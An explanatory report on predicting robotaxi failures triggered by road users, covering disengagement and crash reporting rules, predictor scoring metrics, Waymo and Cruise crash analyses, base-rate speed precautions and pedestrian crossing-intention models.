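# Predicting autonomous vehicle failures caused by road users: what is possible, and how to deploy human supervisors

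## What these failures are and who tries to foresee them

Autonomous vehicles are road vehicles driven by software. Some of their failures begin with the act of someone outside the vehicle, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb or a driver running a red light. The term road-user-triggered failure covers crashes, near-crashes and forced human interventions that begin this way. Developers, regulators, insurers and academic researchers all try to foresee these failures, though they often mean different things by "foresee".

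In an invented case, a robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself) is going down a residential street at 25 miles per hour at ten past three on a school day. Cars and a delivery van are parked along the kerb. A boy of about seven is walking along the pavement. The van briefly hides him, then he comes out into the road from in front of it, ten metres from the robotaxi's bumper. At 25 miles per hour, the robotaxi covers that distance in nine-tenths of a second.

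Someone who talks about "predicting" this failure may have any of four questions in mind:

1. What will this person do next? The boy might keep walking or might cross. Developers' prediction teams work on this, as do the academics who study motion forecasting.
2. Will the vehicle cope? If he does cross, the robotaxi may stop with room to spare, or it may not. A smaller group of researchers tries to predict failures of the driving system itself.
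3. How often do such failures happen here? Safety analysts, insurers and regulators count events per mile or per hour on streets like this one. The result is a base rate, a frequency that holds before anyone knows anything about the particular moment.
4. Will a human supervisor catch it? That depends on where the supervisor sits and what they were looking at, and it belongs to human-factors research.

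The answers can easily differ. A forecast can be wrong about the boy without causing harm, because the car was doing 12 miles per hour and stopped. It can also be right about him but come a moment too late to help.

An example with made-up numbers shows how the questions are related. Suppose someone steps out in front of the vehicle on one in 10,000 passes down such streets, and the vehicle fails to brake in time by itself on one in 100 of those occasions. The vehicle then fails once per million passes. If a person in the driver's seat prevents a crash in half of those cases, one pass in two million ends in a crash. Driving more slowly reduces the one-in-100 rate but leaves the one-in-10,000 rate roughly unchanged. A better forecast of the boy's path changes neither rate unless the vehicle slows down in response.

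Many failures fall outside the definition. In November 2026 Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, issued two recalls on one day, each apparently covering its whole fleet. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reported that one concerned vehicles that had entered closed freeway lanes and the other concerned vehicles that had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Driving into a closed lane is mostly a misreading of the road and can happen without any road user doing anything. An officer's gesture, however, is an act by someone outside the vehicle, so such an incident would count if it led to a near-crash or forced a human to step in.

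### How the vehicle drives, and who watches it

Engineers usually describe automated driving as a pipeline. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction generates several paths that each moving object might take over the next few seconds, with a probability for each. Planning uses those forecasts to choose the vehicle's path and speed, and control turns the plan into steering and braking. The loop repeats many times a second. Some newer systems use a single neural network for most of this work, so the stages still describe what the system does but no longer correspond to separate pieces of software.

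Regulators divide driving in much the same way. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, defines the "dynamic driving task" as everything a driver does in real time: steering, controlling speed, detecting and classifying objects, responding to them, and planning manoeuvres. The definition excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip.

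The vehicle can fail to account for the boy at each stage. Perception cannot detect him while the van hides him. Two seconds earlier he may have been in plain view, but the prediction software may have put nearly all its probability on his walking straight on. The planner could have slowed the vehicle beside the van simply because vans hide people, even without a forecast about this boy.

Who is responsible at that moment depends on the kind of system. A driver-assistance system may steer, brake and keep its lane for miles, but a person has to watch it constantly and remains the driver. The California DMV excludes such cars from its definition of an autonomous vehicle, which must be able to do the whole driving task on a sustained basis without being constantly watched. Autonomous vehicles start at Level 3 on the scale published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. A Level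 3 system may still prompt a human to take over. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has to handle emergencies itself, and when it cannot continue, it must come to a stable stop, which regulators call a minimal risk condition.

Fleets of such vehicles are still small but growing fast. The world's robotaxi fleet more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles in around 20 cities, according to the International Energy Agency's survey *Autonomous vehicles*. Waymo alone had 4,488 by November 2026, according to Rivers, and *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported a plan for 20,000 by the end of 2027. The Chinese operator Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026, according to its results announcement, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Apollo Go, the Chinese company Baidu's robotaxi service, covered about 34 million kilometres of automated driving in the third quarter,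 according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026).

People still supervise these vehicles, in three jobs. A safety driver sits in the driver's seat, watches, and takes control when needed. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's new rules, lists what this person has to monitor: the surroundings, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the software handles the scene. Safety drivers have to keep up this demanding level of attention even though, on most days, they never need to take control.

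Remote assistance means giving a vehicle advice or permission from afar while it still drives itself. Remote driving means steering and braking the vehicle from afar over a data link. An assistant might tell a robotaxi stuck behind the delivery van that it may cross the centre line to get round it. But an assistant could not grasp the scene, let alone advise on it, in the nine-tenths of a second available after the boy appears.

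### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when the system gives up control or a human takes it, ending automated driving. Much of the early public evidence on how these vehicles fail consists of disengagement counts, but the two kinds of disengagement mean different things.

In a system-initiated disengagement, the software detects a problem, such as a failed sensor or a road layout outside its limits, and hands over control. A log of these events contains only the problems the software noticed, so it would probably omit the boy if the van hid him until the last moment. In a human-initiated disengagement, the safety driver takes over, perhaps to save the boy, perhaps because the gap beside the van looked tight. The number of these disengagements therefore reflects the driver's caution as much as the vehicle's ability. No one observes what the vehicle would have done if the driver had waited,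 although developers can estimate it by replaying the scene in simulation.

These weaknesses matter when someone takes a falling count of disengagements as evidence of safety. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accepted that extrapolating the trend in disengagements per mile is useful for planning a test programme, but argued against basing safety decisions on it. The count could fall because the software improved, but it could equally fall because the streets were quieter or the drivers more relaxed.

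California has now replaced this measure with a narrower one. Its old rules made companies report every deactivation of automated driving, including precautionary and routine ones, and the California DMV concluded that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Under these rules, companies must report takeovers in which a test driver responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

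That filter is sensible for judging software reliability, but it may lose information about failures triggered by road users. Suppose a safety driver brakes for the boy half a second before the robotaxi would have. Nothing has obviously malfunctioned, so under the wording of the new rule the company might have no takeover to report. The company must still report crashes to the department, but researchers would most like data on the near-misses in which a human prevented a crash, because there are many more of these than crashes.

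### How early a warning can come

The prediction horizon is the time between a prediction and the predicted event. For the boy and the van, it could range from days to a fraction of a second, and the evidence differs at each horizon.

Days ahead, an operator can tell from maps and records that the street has a school at one end, parked cars on both sides and perhaps a history of hard braking. The operator doesn't know that this boy will cross this afternoon, but can route vehicles elsewhere, cap their speed or put safety drivers in them. Waymo's trouble on freeways led to a decision of this type. Rivers counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November 2026 and three more on 9 November. California barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo then withdrew freeway trips nationwide. Neither step required predicting in which construction zone the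 next incident would happen. The California DMV can also impose milder restrictions on vehicles with test permits, by shrinking a fleet in one area, shortening its hours, or requiring a test driver in the vehicle under certain conditions.

The time of day and local events help somewhat in predicting failures minutes ahead, for example when school lets out at three or a fire closes the next street. California's rules provide for one warning on this timescale, the emergency geofencing message, which emergency officials use to direct a company's vehicles to leave or avoid an area. A fleet operator could also take precautions itself, for instance by lowering speeds around schools for half an hour.

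Warnings made days or minutes ahead are normally base-rate warnings, which indicate that failures are more frequent in this kind of place or at this kind of time, not that one is about to happen. Zhao and colleagues modeled crashes by assuming that every mile carries the same probability of failure, independently of every other mile. They thought this common simplification was an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, and it may well be for judging a vehicle's overall safety. An analyst producing base-rate warnings has to drop it, because those warnings depend on distinguishing a mile past a school from a mile past a warehouse.

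Seconds before a possible failure, the evidence is about a person, such as the boy turning towards the kerb or looking across the road at a friend. This makes it possible to raise an event alarm, a notice that a particular failure is expected within seconds. The vehicle's own software can use those seconds very well, by slowing down or moving over. A safety driver can use them if already attentive.

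With less than a second to go, the boy is coming out from behind the van and the only response left is automatic braking. How well that works depends largely on how fast the vehicle was already travelling.

### How to score a predictor

Claims about prediction are hard to compare without a few standard measures, which can be defined with a small invented example. An operator divides 278 hours of driving into 100,000 ten-second windows. At the start of each window, a predictor either sounds an alarm or stays silent. Failures follow in 100 windows, far more than any real fleet would tolerate, but the high rate keeps the numbers readable.

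| | Failure followed | No failure followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| No alarm | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of real events that the predictor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of uneventful moments it wrongly flags, here 999 of 99,900, or 1%. Precision, the share of alarms followed by a real event, is only 80 of 1,079, or about 7%.

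The cause is the rarity of the events. If *b* is the base rate per window, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If failures were ten times rarer and the predictor were unchanged, precision would drop to 0.8%. Real crashes are much rarer than that. The false positive rate is also easier for the people answering the alarms to judge when it is expressed as false alarms per hour. A 1% false positive rate on ten-second windows means 3.6 false alarms per vehicle per hour, or about 16,000 an hour for a fleet the size of Waymo's if every vehicle were driving.

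Plain accuracy, the share of windows that the predictor gets right, misleads for the same reason. The predictor in the table is right 99.0% of the time. A device that never sounds at all would be right 99.9% of the time. (Any given set of information also has an accuracy ceiling, the best accuracy that any predictor could reach from it.)

Many predictors give a probability instead of a yes or no. A predictor is well calibrated if events follow about 10% of the time when it gives a 10% chance, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration is useful, but a well-calibrated predictor may still be unable to distinguish moments that precede an event from those that don't. A predictor that gave every window in the table a probability of 0.1% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help in choosing when to brake.

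The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve measures how well a predictor tells windows with a failure from windows without one. An operator can choose the probability threshold at which the alarm sounds. Lowering it raises both recall and the false positive rate, and the ROC curve plots one against the other across all thresholds. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen window with a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen window without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, whatever the base rate. Straight lines from the single point in the table to the lower-left and upper-right corners of the plot give an area of about 0.9, which is high even though 93% of the predictor's alarms are false.

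None of these measures includes the prediction horizon either. An alarm four seconds before the boy steps out counts the same towards recall as one 0.3 seconds before, unless the evaluator sets a minimum warning time in advance and scores any later alarm as a miss.

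## Counting failures and warning from base rates

To calculate a base rate, analysts must first decide which events to count, which is hard because most crashes have more than one cause. In Denver in August 2026, a Waymo robotaxi was yielding to a pedestrian when the driver behind ran into it. Police cited that driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to count this crash under pedestrians or tailgating.

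### Attributing a failure

The trigger of a crash, meaning the act that began it, is separate from legal fault, which police and courts decide, and from whether the vehicle could have avoided the crash, which is an engineering question. A crash that someone else triggered may still have been avoidable. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their own software in each role. According to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, the software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo was testing its own product in simulation, but the results suggest that an operator has a good deal of control over failures that other people trigger.

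A workable method is to trace events back from the injury, recording each act that changed the outcome and what the vehicle's sensors had detected by then. Any harm the vehicle added after the first contact gets its own entry. Two crashes in which another driver knocked a person into a driverless car's path show why.

The first happened in San Francisco in October 2023 and involved a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company. *Waymo Fatality Likely Not-At-Fault* (Templeton, 2026) describes how a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal, knocked her into the robotaxi's path and fled. The robotaxi hit her and stopped on top of her, then dragged her as it tried to pull over.

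The first contact was a road-user-triggered failure, but the dragging was the system's own failure, because nobody outside the vehicle made it move again. Its software began a routine manoeuvre to pull over to a safer place while a person was underneath the car. Any crash that left someone there could have set off the same manoeuvre, whoever caused it, so the remedy was to change the software. Better predictions of pedestrian behaviour would not have helped prevent the dragging.

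Templeton also looks at the seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian. She had crossed the robotaxi's lane and then the Nissan's, and had turned back from the oncoming traffic. Templeton argues that the robotaxi could have stopped before reaching her if it had pulled away from the green light more slowly. That judgement has the benefit of hindsight, but the robotaxi was empty and had nobody behind it, so a slower start would have delayed almost no one. One crash therefore yields three entries: an arguable missed precaution, a contact that others triggered, and a system failure. The system failure did Cruise the most damage, together with the company's failure to mention it to the press and regulators. California took Cruise's cars off the road, and the company eventually shut down.

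The second crash happened in Dallas, late on Friday 7 August 2026. A man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk when a driver hit him and pushed him into an empty Waymo robotaxi coming the other way, according to Fox 4 News' *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. He died in hospital. Templeton adds distances and speeds from police and Waymo. The robotaxi was doing 24 mph when it detected the man entering the far side of the road, about 150 feet away, and it slowed in case he crossed into its lane. The driver's SUV, doing 35 mph in a 30 mph zone, then hit him and threw him an estimated 30 feet. He struck the left rear of the robotaxi, which had slowed to 5 mph. Police found nobody at fault.

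At 24 mph a car takes just over four seconds to cover 150 feet. Templeton puts its full-braking distance at 28 feet, so the robotaxi had room to stop completely. But pedestrians often step off the far kerb, and a car that stopped for each of them would be impractical in a city and a hazard to the traffic behind it. The robotaxi reasonably forecast that this man might enter the lane, and its response was reasonable too. To foresee the actual failure, it would have had to predict that the SUV would hit him and where he would land. Templeton notes that if the robotaxi had not braked at all, it might have been past the spot before he arrived. But braking was the right choice given what the vehicle could have known at the time, and an analyst has to judge avoidability on that basis. On the published facts, the Dallas incident was a road-user-triggered failure with no separate system failure to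 record.

Waymo's school bus violations should be counted separately. American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for one and then drove past. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the sequence of events. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. In one, a robotaxi stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Atlanta's schools recorded six more violations. Waymo issued a recall covering over 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the software fix by mid-November. On 9 November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the fix.

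In these incidents the school buses were following their weekday routine, so there was no surprising act to forecast. The fault was in the driving system, and it was systematic, meaning it recurred in a context that could be identified in advance. Such failures are the easiest to plan for. Even without knowing which bus its car will pass illegally, an operator can get the bus timetable and keep its cars off those streets at those hours until it has evidence that a fix works.

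If a car illegally passes a stopped bus with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct stops in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which equals 5% when *p* ≈ 3/*n*. An operator therefore needs about 3,000 consecutive correct stops before it can say, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is below one in 1,000. We can't calculate a rate from the 19 violations in Austin without knowing how many stopped buses the cars handled correctly.

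Tracing causes by hand is slow. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, tried to automate it for takeovers by safety drivers, starting from 2,843 disengagements on the streets of Beijing and Guangzhou. They sorted the critical ones into four classes:

- a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road
- another vehicle cutting in dangerously
- a casual takeover with no real cause
- a fault outside the driving policy, such as an obstacle that perception missed

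Their method forecasts where each person or vehicle will be one second later, using a model of how road users moved in the driving software's past experience. It then searches back through the recording from the takeover until it finds a moment when someone's actual position had a probability below 0.01%, and treats that moment as the start of the cause. If it finds no such moment, it classes the takeover as casual or as a fault elsewhere.

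Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 frames of normal driving, which stood in for casual takeovers, and it correctly found no cause in 92.5% of them. The figure rose to 99.7% when they considered only road users within 20 metres. In 600 simulated frames in which a stand-in driver stopped for rubbish on the road, the method was right 94.7% of the time. These tests measure how rarely it picks out a road user wrongly. The paper offers only individual examples to show how well it finds the right one. The method also defines "improbable" by the software's own history, so if the software had little experience of school streets, the method would name ordinary children as the cause.

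In that study, retraining the driving software on scenes that began at the moment of takeover hardly improved it, because the trouble had usually started earlier. A log that begins when the safety driver takes over therefore probably misses the cause.

### What the public records contain

The main American source is NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Each report has coded fields, such as the date, the vehicle's speed and the worst injury, followed by a short narrative. A report from March 2026, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, describes a Waymo that stopped on a narrow street in Dallas for two pedestrians standing between parked cars and was then in a collision with an SUV. These details are in the narrative, so counting crashes near parked cars means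 reading the narratives one by one.

For *Rise of the machines* (2026), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, read the narratives in federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024. The 1,692 records covered 977 incidents, because companies and their contractors had often reported the same crash several times. The researchers removed events off public roads, events that weren't really crashes and crashes of cars under manual control, which left 736 incidents with usable narratives. They judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of these to the police.

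The automated vehicle struck the other party in 22 of those 159 crashes (14%) and was, or may have been, the main contributor in 23 (14%). The two groups only partly overlap. Among the 53 front-to-rear crashes, the researchers judged the automated vehicle a likely or possible main contributor in seven, but it did the striking in only three, so another vehicle hit it in at least four of the seven. An operator that blamed every rear-end crash on the other driver would miss these cases.

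Teoh and colleagues also counted a pedestrian as involved only if a vehicle touched them. By that rule, the Denver crash is a rear-end crash with no pedestrian involved. The rule is sensible for comparing robotaxis with human drivers, because police data follow it too, but pedestrian crash counts therefore understate how often pedestrians trigger failures.

NHTSA changed its crash reporting rules in June 2025. Companies previously had to report any damage, but a crash without injuries must now involve more than $1,000 of damage to be reportable, unless it involved a single vehicle or the automated vehicle struck something (Waymo, 2025). If another driver lightly bumps a robotaxi, the company may not have to report it, but it must still report the robotaxi's own light bumps. This alone will probably lower the share of minor crashes in the federal data that other people triggered, so a trend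 line for minor crashes across that date would be misleading.

California's disengagement reports cover takeovers that don't appear in crash files. Under the old rules, companies described the causes in their own words. Google, whose car project became Waymo, used labels such as "recklessly behaving road user" and "incorrect behavior prediction" in its early reports. The first label describes a trigger and the second a software fault, so one takeover could easily fit both. The rules of April 2026 no longer require reports of takeovers in which the system was working normally, so operators will have to keep their own count of takeovers caused by reckless road users.

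### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo is the only large operator to publish the mileage needed to turn crash counts into rates. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five urban areas. Over that distance, the company counts seven crashes that injured a pedestrian, or one per 39 million miles. It would expect 93 from average human drivers over the same mileage in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways.

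Seven is a small number, and chance alone could have made it four or eleven. If crashes occur independently at a steady rate, the count over a fixed mileage follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of *k* crashes when λ are expected is e^(−λ)λ^*k*/*k*!. The exact 95% interval for λ runs from 2.81, where seven or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to 14.42, where seven or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing 271.3 million miles by these two values gives a range from one crash per 96 million miles to one per 19 million, so the true rate could differ from the estimate by a factor of two or more.

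The same calculation works for the other kinds of injury crash that Waymo lists.

| Injury crashes through June 2026 | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Million miles per Waymo crash | 95% interval (million miles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 39 | 19–96 |
| Motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 34 | 17–79 |
| Cyclist | 9 | 65 | 30 | 16–66 |
| Vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 18 | 11–32 |
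| Vehicles front to rear | 88 | 169 | 3.1 | 2.5–3.8 |

Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another vehicle probably hit the robotaxi. In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues examined, other drivers hit the Waymo 13 times and the Waymo hit another vehicle twice. Of the three fatal collisions involving Waymo's cars, two began when a human driver hit an empty robotaxi from behind, according to Westword, and the third was the one in Dallas. In one of the two, Templeton writes, the robotaxi slowed more than usual because pedestrians were in the driveway it was turning into, and the motorcyclist behind did not stop in time. An operator worried about failures caused by other road users should perhaps focus first on vehicles hitting its cars from behind.

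Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, because it considers fault a legal determination. It also classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone in the sequence. In Miami Beach in July 2026, for example, a driver making a U-turn hit a cyclist, and the bicycle flew into the front of a stationary Waymo. The federal report, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, lists a serious injury. Later that month, a driver in Los Angeles struck a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and hit a Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. Including such crashes is right for a base rate, since the operator wants to know how often its vehicles end up in crashes, but it means the counts are not a list of the software's mistakes.

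Quartz summarised critics' objections to Waymo's comparison with human drivers: the company publishes it and supplies much of the data, the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, and severe crashes are still few. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from mandatory federal reports, and that anyone can download the data and repeat the calculations. Teoh and colleagues, who worked independently but relied on Waymo's mileage, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers had. This supports the overall picture but provides little evidence about pedestrians, because in 50 million miles they found only one pedestrian crash serious enough to report to the police. The rate was 0.24 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.03 to 1.69, which is compatible with either a huge improvement or a deterioration. For cyclists the ratio was 1.19, based on three crashes.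 Waymo's 93% reduction for pedestrians therefore still depends on the company's own analysis.

A more technical objection concerns crashes that human drivers never report. Waymo raises the human injury figures on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Without that adjustment, the expected number of pedestrian crashes falls from 93 to about 63, but the reduction is still 89%.

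Teoh and colleagues also point out that robotaxis often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. About half the driverless Waymos in their sample of police-reportable crashes had no occupants. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by a similar proportion to injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. The objection matters little for pedestrian injuries, because the person at risk is outside the car. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person.

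An operator that wants a base rate for its own vehicles can ignore most of these disputes, because they are about the human side of the comparison. It needs only the seven crashes and the miles. But the one-in-39-million figure pools several generations of software and five quite different areas, and it leaves out every near-miss and every contact without an injury.

### What a base-rate warning can offer

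Suppose an operator learns that some context, such as streets beside schools at the end of the school day, has ten times the average rate of pedestrian injury crashes. Even with an effect this strong, there would be only one such crash per 3.9 million miles driven in that context. If each school street is a quarter of a mile long, cars would drive down one about 15.5 million times for each injury crash.

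An alarm on every pass would therefore be false about 15 million times for each time it was right, and anyone who had to respond would soon stop doing so. The warning is useful only if the response causes almost no disruption per pass and needs no human attention. Slowing from 25 to 20 mph over a quarter of a mile adds nine seconds, or about 39,000 vehicle-hours over 15.5 million passes. If we assume the lower speed would prevent half of the injury crashes, that is about 78,000 vehicle-hours of delay for each crash prevented. On an average street, the same precaution would add 780,000 vehicle-hours per crash prevented. Using the warning to decide where to slow down therefore cuts the delay per prevented crash by a factor of ten, even though it predicts nothing about a particular child. The slower speed also reduces near-misses and minor contacts, which this calculation leaves out.

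Other standing precautions work the same way. An operator can choose a slightly longer route, move pick-up points away from a school entrance, or keep untested software off the street at certain hours. The operator makes these decisions once, in a map or timetable, and the car follows them without alerting a supervisor.

A base-rate warning also misses many crashes. A flagged context's share of crashes equals its share of miles times its crash rate relative to the fleet average. If the school streets account for 2% of miles and have ten times the average rate of pedestrian injury crashes, they contain 20% of those crashes. The other 80% happen on streets with no warning, so the vehicle still has to drive well there. Flagging more streets covers more crashes, but the added streets are normally less dangerous than the first ones, so precautions there prevent fewer crashes per mile.

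### Which places and times are riskier

Human drivers' injury crash rates can vary greatly by place. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues estimated 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, using the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's estimate is 6.71, weighted towards the parts of the city where its own cars drive most. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, but without it Waymo's figure is still about 4.6, or 3.6 times Teoh and colleagues' figure. For Phoenix, removing the adjustment makes the two estimates almost identical, at 1.3. The sources' data and years differ somewhat, but most of the San Francisco gap probably reflects a real difference between dense city streets and the wider region, which a risk map with one rate for the whole region would hide.

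There is less evidence on time of day. Waymo cites research by its own staff that found higher crash rates late at night than during the day. It does not adjust its comparison with human drivers for this, because the public mileage figures are annual averages. Teoh and colleagues also lacked mileage by hour. In their data, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. Without hourly mileage, nobody can tell whether robotaxis perform worse at night or do a larger share of their driving then.

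This difficulty is worse for schools and parked cars. According to the NTSB, the federal crash investigator, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a Santa Monica school zone at about 8:30 one morning in January 2026 (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026)). One such crash is a reason to look at school streets, but an analyst can't calculate a multiplier from it. The multiplier is the crash rate per mile beside schools divided by the rate elsewhere, which requires the mileage in both. The public crash files don't contain that mileage, but an operator's own logs record it by street and minute, and they could record parked cars too.

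An operator has too few crashes to tell which places are more dangerous. If 2% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles were beside schools, as in the earlier example, that would be 5.4 million miles. At the average crash rate, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes in those miles would be 0.14. At ten times that rate it would be 1.4, and there would still be a one-in-four chance of seeing none. Even the published record with the most miles is therefore too small to reveal a tenfold difference in risk reliably. An operator can instead count something more frequent, such as hard braking for pedestrians, provided it checks that the places with a lot of hard braking are also the places where people get hurt. Or it can use a map of human drivers' crashes, which are far more numerous.

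Borrowing works only if robotaxis and human drivers crash in the same places. Waymo's figures allow a rough test between cities.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta area | 6.44 | 0.81 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 |

Human drivers have 3.4 times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix, but Waymo's cars have only 1.2 times as many. Chance can't explain the difference, since the 95% interval for Waymo's ratio, based on a little over 50 crashes in each city, is roughly 0.8 to 1.7. Los Angeles is the second-safest of the five cities for human drivers and the worst for Waymo, though the counts in Austin and Atlanta are too small to rank those two precisely. On this evidence, a map of all human injury crashes is a poor guide to where robotaxis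 will have injury crashes.

The types of crash may explain this. About 40% of the injury crashes Waymo would expect human drivers to have happen at intersections, and its own cars have almost eliminated these. A map of human crashes largely shows where people misjudge intersections. The crashes robotaxis still have are mainly other drivers hitting them from behind, which depends more on how closely people follow and how often the robotaxi brakes.

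The test covers all injury crashes across whole cities. A street-by-street map of pedestrian crashes alone may transfer better from human drivers to autonomous vehicles, because some causes, such as a child running out from between parked cars, don't depend on who is driving. An operator that uses human crash data should therefore take only the pedestrian crashes, and compare the resulting map with its own hard-braking records before using the map to set speeds.

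## Predicting what a road user will do next

A speed map slows the car beside a school regardless of who is on the pavement. Once a person is in view, the vehicle's software can also predict what that person will do. Many academic papers cover predicting whether a pedestrian near the road is about to cross in front of the car. Most of the predictors in these papers use a single forward-facing camera. Robotaxis also have lidar and radar, so the published scores are only a rough guide to how well an operator's own software performs.

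### From half a second of video to a probability

Li and Müller (2025), in *Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction Using Multimodal Fusion Network*, describe a fairly typical predictor, called P-MFNet. Suppose it is running on the robotaxi from the earlier example, while the boy is still in plain view on the pavement. It works as follows:

1. The software takes the last half-second of video, which is 16 frames.
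2. It draws a box around the boy in each frame. The box gives his position in the image, and its movement between frames indicates how he is moving.
3. A pose-estimation program marks 18 points on his body, such as knees, shoulders and eyes.
4. Two other programs process the whole frame. One labels each pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on, and the other estimates how far away everything is.
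5. The network combines all this with a close-up of the boy, the distances within that close-up, and the car's own speed. It gives more weight to some inputs and frames than to others, and usually most to the last few frames.
6. The output is a probability that he will cross one or two seconds later. A threshold turns it into a yes or a no.

P-MFNet has no separate input for gaze or traffic lights, though both may be visible in the images. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) describes a network, MFT, that has inputs for both. For each frame, MFT receives labels for whether the pedestrian is walking, looking at the car or gesturing, the light's colour, the number of lanes, and whether there is a crosswalk. These labels come from the dataset's annotations. A vehicle would have to infer them from its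 own sensors and would sometimes get them wrong, so MFT would probably score lower on the road.

### Wanting to cross, crossing and being at risk

Papers often use "intention" and "action" interchangeably, but Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024), in *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, treat them as separate questions and add a third. The three questions are whether a pedestrian wants to cross, whether they will cross in front of the car instead of waiting for it to pass, and whether they will end up in its path if they do cross.

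Nobody can observe what a pedestrian wants, so for PIE, one of the two main datasets, people watched video clips and said whether they thought the pedestrian wanted to cross. They thought 1,285 of 1,834 pedestrians (70%) did, but only about 28% of the pedestrians in the dataset crossed in front of the car.

The viewers' votes also give a rough idea of how well people do at this task. If we treat "wants to cross" as a forecast that the pedestrian will cross in front of the car, Rasouli and Kotseruba's breakdown of the test clips implies that the viewers caught about 96% of the crossings, but that only about 36% of their positive forecasts came true. Their precision would probably have been higher if the researchers had asked about crossing in front of the car, since someone who wants to cross may sensibly wait, or cross behind it. Still, the viewers missed very few of the people who crossed,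 which matters more for a driver than avoiding false alarms.

Software is poor at predicting whether a pedestrian wants to cross. Rasouli and Kotseruba tested four predictors with three possible outputs (yes, no or unsure), which matched human viewers' judgment in 70% to 76% of clips. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. The predictors did better on whether the pedestrian would actually cross, and the best, PedFormer, was right 89% of the time.

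Rasouli and Kotseruba tested risk prediction by dividing the image into vertical strips and having PedFormer predict how close to the centre of the car's view each pedestrian would be three seconds later. PedFormer chose the right one of six risk levels in 80% of the PIE clips, but its accuracy averaged over the six levels was only 42%. It did best at the edges of the image, where people are often standing still and pose little danger, but a planner mostly needs predictions about the centre.

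### Why scores differ so much between datasets

Before 2021, researchers tested models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross in incompatible ways. Some included video in which the pedestrian had already started to cross, which made the task much easier. *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2021) set common rules that most later papers follow. The model gets 16 frames of video, ending one to two seconds before the pedestrian starts to cross or, if they never cross, before the last frame in which they are visible.

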